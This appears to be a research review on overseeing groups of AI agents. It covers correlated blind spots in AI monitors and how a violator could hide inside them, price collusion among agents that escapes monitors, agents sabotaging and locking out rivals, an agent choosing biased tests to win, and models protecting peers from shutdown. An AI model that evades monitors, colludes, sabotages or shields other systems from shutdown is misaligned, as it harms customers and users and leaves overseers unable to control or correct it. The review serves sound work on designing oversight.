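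Most of these groups had between four and ten members, and larger ones may behave worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for games in which nobody could punish and players saw only how many others had cooperated. They then simulated users copying whichever strategies earned the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare fell. In their public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 2/n in a group of n, which is 0.5 among four players but only 0.03 among 64. Peer enforcement would have to offset a larger loss in the larger group, and if players were anonymous, nobody could tell whom to punish.

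### What the simulated stakes leave untested

As in the experiments with students, the software imposes every penalty. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, an agent that the platform removes cannot resist, find another market or return under a new name. The results therefore do not show whether agents could restrain a system as strong as the one Hendrycks worries about.

Retaliation is largely missing too. Ye and Steinhardt's agents did not learn who had reported them, and Teo's did not learn who had punished them. Outside a simulation, a company whose agent lost its place in a market would want to know who was responsible, and might sue or make accusations of its own. The threat of retaliation could discourage reporting, as it discouraged punishment in Nikiforakis's experiments.

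A removed agent loses only points, and it is unclear how much that matters to a language model. The rewards were also spread fairly evenly over the rounds, so no single report was worth much. Real stakes may be much more uneven, and the escalating formula is weakest against an agent that waits for one valuable opportunity to make a false report. After 20 accurate reports and a single false one, that agent's reputation is still 22/26, or about 0.85. This is higher than a newcomer's and high enough to trigger a check, so only the verifier would protect the rival the agent had accused.

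## AI agents that err alike, collude or protect each other

A platform could add more verifiers so that no single mistake decides whether an agent stays. This helps much less if the verifiers make the same mistakes on the same cases, which researchers call correlated error. AI monitors can also fail together because they collude or will not report one another.

### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

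Suppose three AI reviewers check every action, and each misses 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given violation with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. All three miss the 10% of violations that fall inside it. Outside it, each reviewer independently misses one violation in nine, so all three miss another 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.1%, of all violations. The total is about 10%, more than twelve times the figure for independent reviewers. Adding seven more reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly lower the total.

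In the deterrence condition, the blind spot lowers q from 0.992 to about 0.9, which would rarely matter by itself. But a violator that knows where the blind spot is can keep all its violations inside it, which reduces q to zero. An agent that runs on the same model as its reviewers might find the blind spot fairly easily, because it probably has the same one.

Correlated errors also put the innocent at risk, because three copies of one reviewer may well misread the same harmless action.

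Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two reviewers. If they miss violations at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is 0 if two reviewers' misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same violations. For any two reviewers in the example, ρ is about 0.44.

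### How alike AI judges are

Developers already use language models as judges to grade other models' answers or choose the better of two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

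An AI judge that shares a mistake with the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models for this reason, especially models from the same company. Judges also underrated stronger models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A weak AI auditor might therefore penalise a more capable agent for being right, which would raise r.

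In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges grade 39 models without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it (average correlation 0.84). This link partly reflected real ability, but it remained after they controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

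This favouritism requires no loyalty or agreement, so removing every channel between the models would not stop it.

More recent work puts a number on how much a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to judges that chose the better of two replies:

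| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five weaker models with public parameters | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The first three judges come from rival companies, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding the five weaker models to the six strong ones doubled the panel's independent information and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only the first three judges was even more accurate, so the panel with the most independent information was not the most accurate. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, those three judges individually averaged only 71% accuracy, and the mixed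 panel outperformed the panel of three, 71.3% to 68.0%. Weaker monitors may therefore be most useful where the best ones are unreliable.

Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent models would almost always have been right. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But Kohli found that human disagreement over the items explained little of the panel's shortfall. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on similar tasks and still got only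 about two votes' worth of information about right and wrong answers.

Average correlations between models' errors can understate the risk that all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a pool failed on the same question. In mathematics, this happened on 5.2% of questions, while a standard statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3%.

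### What makes a panel more independent

Drexler's advice to use differently trained systems is sound, but choosing systems from different companies is a weak way to follow it. If two reviewers each miss 20% of violations, lowering the correlation between their misses (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of violations both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces that share to 4.2%.

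Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice when they trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

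Choosing monitors by their actual mistakes seems to work better. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members, swapping strong models that duplicated one another for models ranked 15th or lower. The diversity of the judges' errors rose by 25–56% by one measure, and accuracy rose slightly.

That method requires cases with known answers, which people may lack when they most need AI monitors. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, people can tell that they share an error without knowing the right answer. This test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. It misses errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject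 the true one.

Letting the monitors confer may not help either. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and these together pointed to the better one. Groups running on most models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Similarly, a monitor that is the only one to notice a violation may fail to mention it, or may give way to the others.

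Most of this research uses quizzes and comparisons of replies, not agents that are trying to hide something. The exact figures may not carry over to such agents, but the direction of the results probably will. An agent that studies its monitors would look for whatever they all miss, and so would do more damage than the random mistakes in these tests.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents running on the same model also tend to act alike. Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, and 18 of them chose the same name for their version of the code. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system all sent it job requests constantly. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but together they made the system almost useless, and it accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

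In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which badly lowered their earnings. The folk theorem relies on some agents still being willing to cooperate with one another and punish defectors, and no such agents are left if everybody defects in the same round. Tennenholtz's identical programs cooperated, but only because each could read the other and was instructed to cooperate with a copy. Similarity by itself makes agents choose alike, whether they choose well or badly.

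Uniform choices can also hurt customers. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. The Danish concrete producers had used published prices in much the same way.

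Telling agents not to collude may not stop them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a 2026 position paper, describes pricing agents running on the DeepSeek-R1 model that kept prices high together even when their instructions forbade it. The researchers could also push the agents towards collusion or competition without another language model detecting it in the agents' written reasoning. They conclude that regulators should certify such agents by how they behave in realistic tests, since there may be no evidence of an agreement.

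Critics reply that these results may come from the artificial markets in the experiments. The position paper answers that real markets have further features that help sellers coordinate, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. This is only partly convincing, because the experimental markets, with few sellers, identical costs and fully visible prices, already have most of what a cartel needs. Real sellers usually have different costs, and new firms can enter.

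Evidence of collusion inside cooperative teams is weaker. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a team a private channel without suggesting that they use it against the others. With 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to its teammates than it did without the channel. Any improvement counted, however small, so chance alone would produce about nine or ten such models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the number rose to 15. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but did not act on the plan, so a monitor that reads only messages would flag agents that had done no harm.

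Agents have also organised outside such simulations. About 1,200 of the agents that OpenAI had set to work independently on a cybersecurity test found one another and formed a hierarchy, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also studied what agents do when their instructions conflict. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

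Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first won by force and then reversed what it had done.

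No agent had broken a rule when the fighting began, because no rule gave any of the languages priority. Each was carrying out its instructions, which looked like an attack to the other two. When the agents retaliated, they punished others that had broken no rule, which gave those agents a real grievance. Weingast's groups had a similar difficulty when they disagreed about what a ruler was allowed to do. An arbiter could have decided at the start which user's instructions came first. The experiment shows how conflict can escalate without an arbiter, but Anthropic did not test how much one would have helped.

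The agents that made peace often did so by creating a rule or finding an arbiter. They left notes explaining what each had been told to do, undid their sabotage and asked a human to decide. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which programming language ran the program fastest. The agent using Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other agents accepted the result.

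A contest is far better than sabotage, but the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for, and those users had no say in the contest. The truces may also have happened partly because all three agents were copies of one another. Agents from rival companies might find it harder to predict or trust one another.

More capable agents are not necessarily more restrained. Anthropic notes that its stronger models often locked the others out before making peace, and that more capable agents can use force more quickly. If an attack does permanent damage, the agent cannot undo it by making peace later.

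### Monitors that protect the systems they watch

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, and found that all eight sometimes acted to protect that model without being asked. If AI monitors behave this way, both q and m fall, because a monitor may neither report a violation nor help punish it.

Ye and Steinhardt's advertising agents were too eager to have others removed, but they gained from losing a rival, whereas Potter's models gained nothing from the shutdown. A designer might therefore have to worry that competing agents will accuse each other falsely and that agents working together will fail to report each other's violations.

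Researchers disagree about why models protect one another. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Potter's team considered several explanations. Models may imitate how people in their training data protect each other, they may avoid harming agents in general, or there may be "something resembling AI solidarity". Peter Wallich, an outside researcher, told WIRED that solidarity was "a bit too anthropomorphic" an explanation, according to The Slop News' *AI models deceive protect their own kind*. He said instead that models do strange things that people should try to understand better.

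The best evidence on this comes from *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models. The researchers confirmed that models protected their peers, especially when the two had worked well together. They then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose his job after a bad review. The four models they tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, and is consistent with both imitation of people and a general reluctance to cause harm.

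The scenarios themselves may have produced the behaviour, which is harder to rule out. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) explains that the researchers designed the tasks so that doing them faithfully would lead to a shutdown. A model might treat such a setting as a story about loyalty or as a test. The rates were also unstable. With more reasoning, they rose for a Gemini model and fell for GPT-5.2, and one model's results differed from those of the original study by more than 20 percentage points. However, models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, which would be surprising if they were simply acting out a story about loyalty. The replication measured only how often models protected others, so the cause remains unclear.

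The remedy depends on the cause. If models are reluctant to cause harm, it might help to have one system report whether an agent broke a rule and let somebody else decide the penalty, much as Rehm's voters were more willing to approve exile when the law named nobody. Solidarity between models would be harder to work around, because the monitor could guess that its report would be used to penalize the agent.

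In the replication, smaller models also generally protected their peers more than larger ones did, though the researchers compared sizes in only one family of models. A small monitor on a mixed panel could therefore add independent judgement but be less likely than a larger one to report its peers.

### Sanctions on agents that can change their names

Idowu and colleagues examine how the tools people use against collusion might work on AI agents. A platform could lower an offender's score, take away some of its tools or exclude it. In one simulation they describe, pricing algorithms learned to collude, but the collusion almost disappeared when the designers added a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that agents divided markets among themselves less when a system enforced the rules as they traded than when there was only a written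 prohibition or no rules.

These penalties work only if the offender cannot escape them. Like a trader on eBay, an agent with a bad record could return under a new name after its developer had changed it slightly, and Idowu and colleagues note that nobody has an accepted standard for when a changed model counts as a new agent. Let K be what an agent loses by abandoning its name and starting again. It will do so whenever the full penalty, m × h, is larger than K, so the threat deters only when

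q × min(m × h, K) ≥ g.

In the five-agent example, the full penalty is 20, q is 0.8 and the gain from a violation is 12. If an agent loses only 5 by taking a new name (K = 5), the expected loss from a violation falls from 16 to 4, and adding more punishers doesn't raise it. K must be at least 15 for the expected loss to offset the gain.

A platform can raise K by asking newcomers for a deposit. A deposit of 10 would be just enough here, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. Another option is to attach the agent's record to the company or person behind it, who cannot change identity as easily. This may be unfair to the owner if the agent learned to collude without anyone intending it, and it requires someone who can identify the owner.

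An owner could also run 1,000 copies of an agent, let one of them break the rule and keep the others' records clean. Excluding only the offender leaves 999 agents that would probably do the same in its place, but excluding every copy punishes agents that have not yet broken the rule. An agent that has lost its reputation for accuracy by making false reports can also return as a newcomer whose word is again enough to trigger a check.

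Leniency for agents that confess may also fail, because copies that reason alike may all keep quiet. Idowu and colleagues note that agents might instead take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. An agent that learned to keep prices high by trial and error may also have nothing to confess, because nothing in it corresponds to knowing it is colluding.

Investigators also need to distinguish agreement from coincidence. Two copies that face the same costs may independently set the same price. Investigators could rerun the market with the agents unable to see one another's prices. If the prices stay equal and high, cutting off contact between the agents will not help customers, and the platform would do better to bring in different sellers. Idowu and colleagues cite evidence that more agents and more varied algorithms reduce collusion, although the research on judges suggests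 that using agents from different companies does not guarantee variety.

Some of the remedies conflict. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents temporary names so that they cannot form lasting partnerships. But if peers cannot recognise an agent, they cannot connect it to what it did before or refuse to deal with it. Anthropic describes agents as having "no reputation to lose", and changing their names would prevent them from ever gaining one.

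A registry could reconcile the two by showing trading partners a temporary name while keeping a permanent record of each agent. Only the registry's operator could then connect a violation to the agent that committed it. Peers could still report what they saw, but they would depend on a third party to identify the agent responsible and could not check whether it had named the right one.
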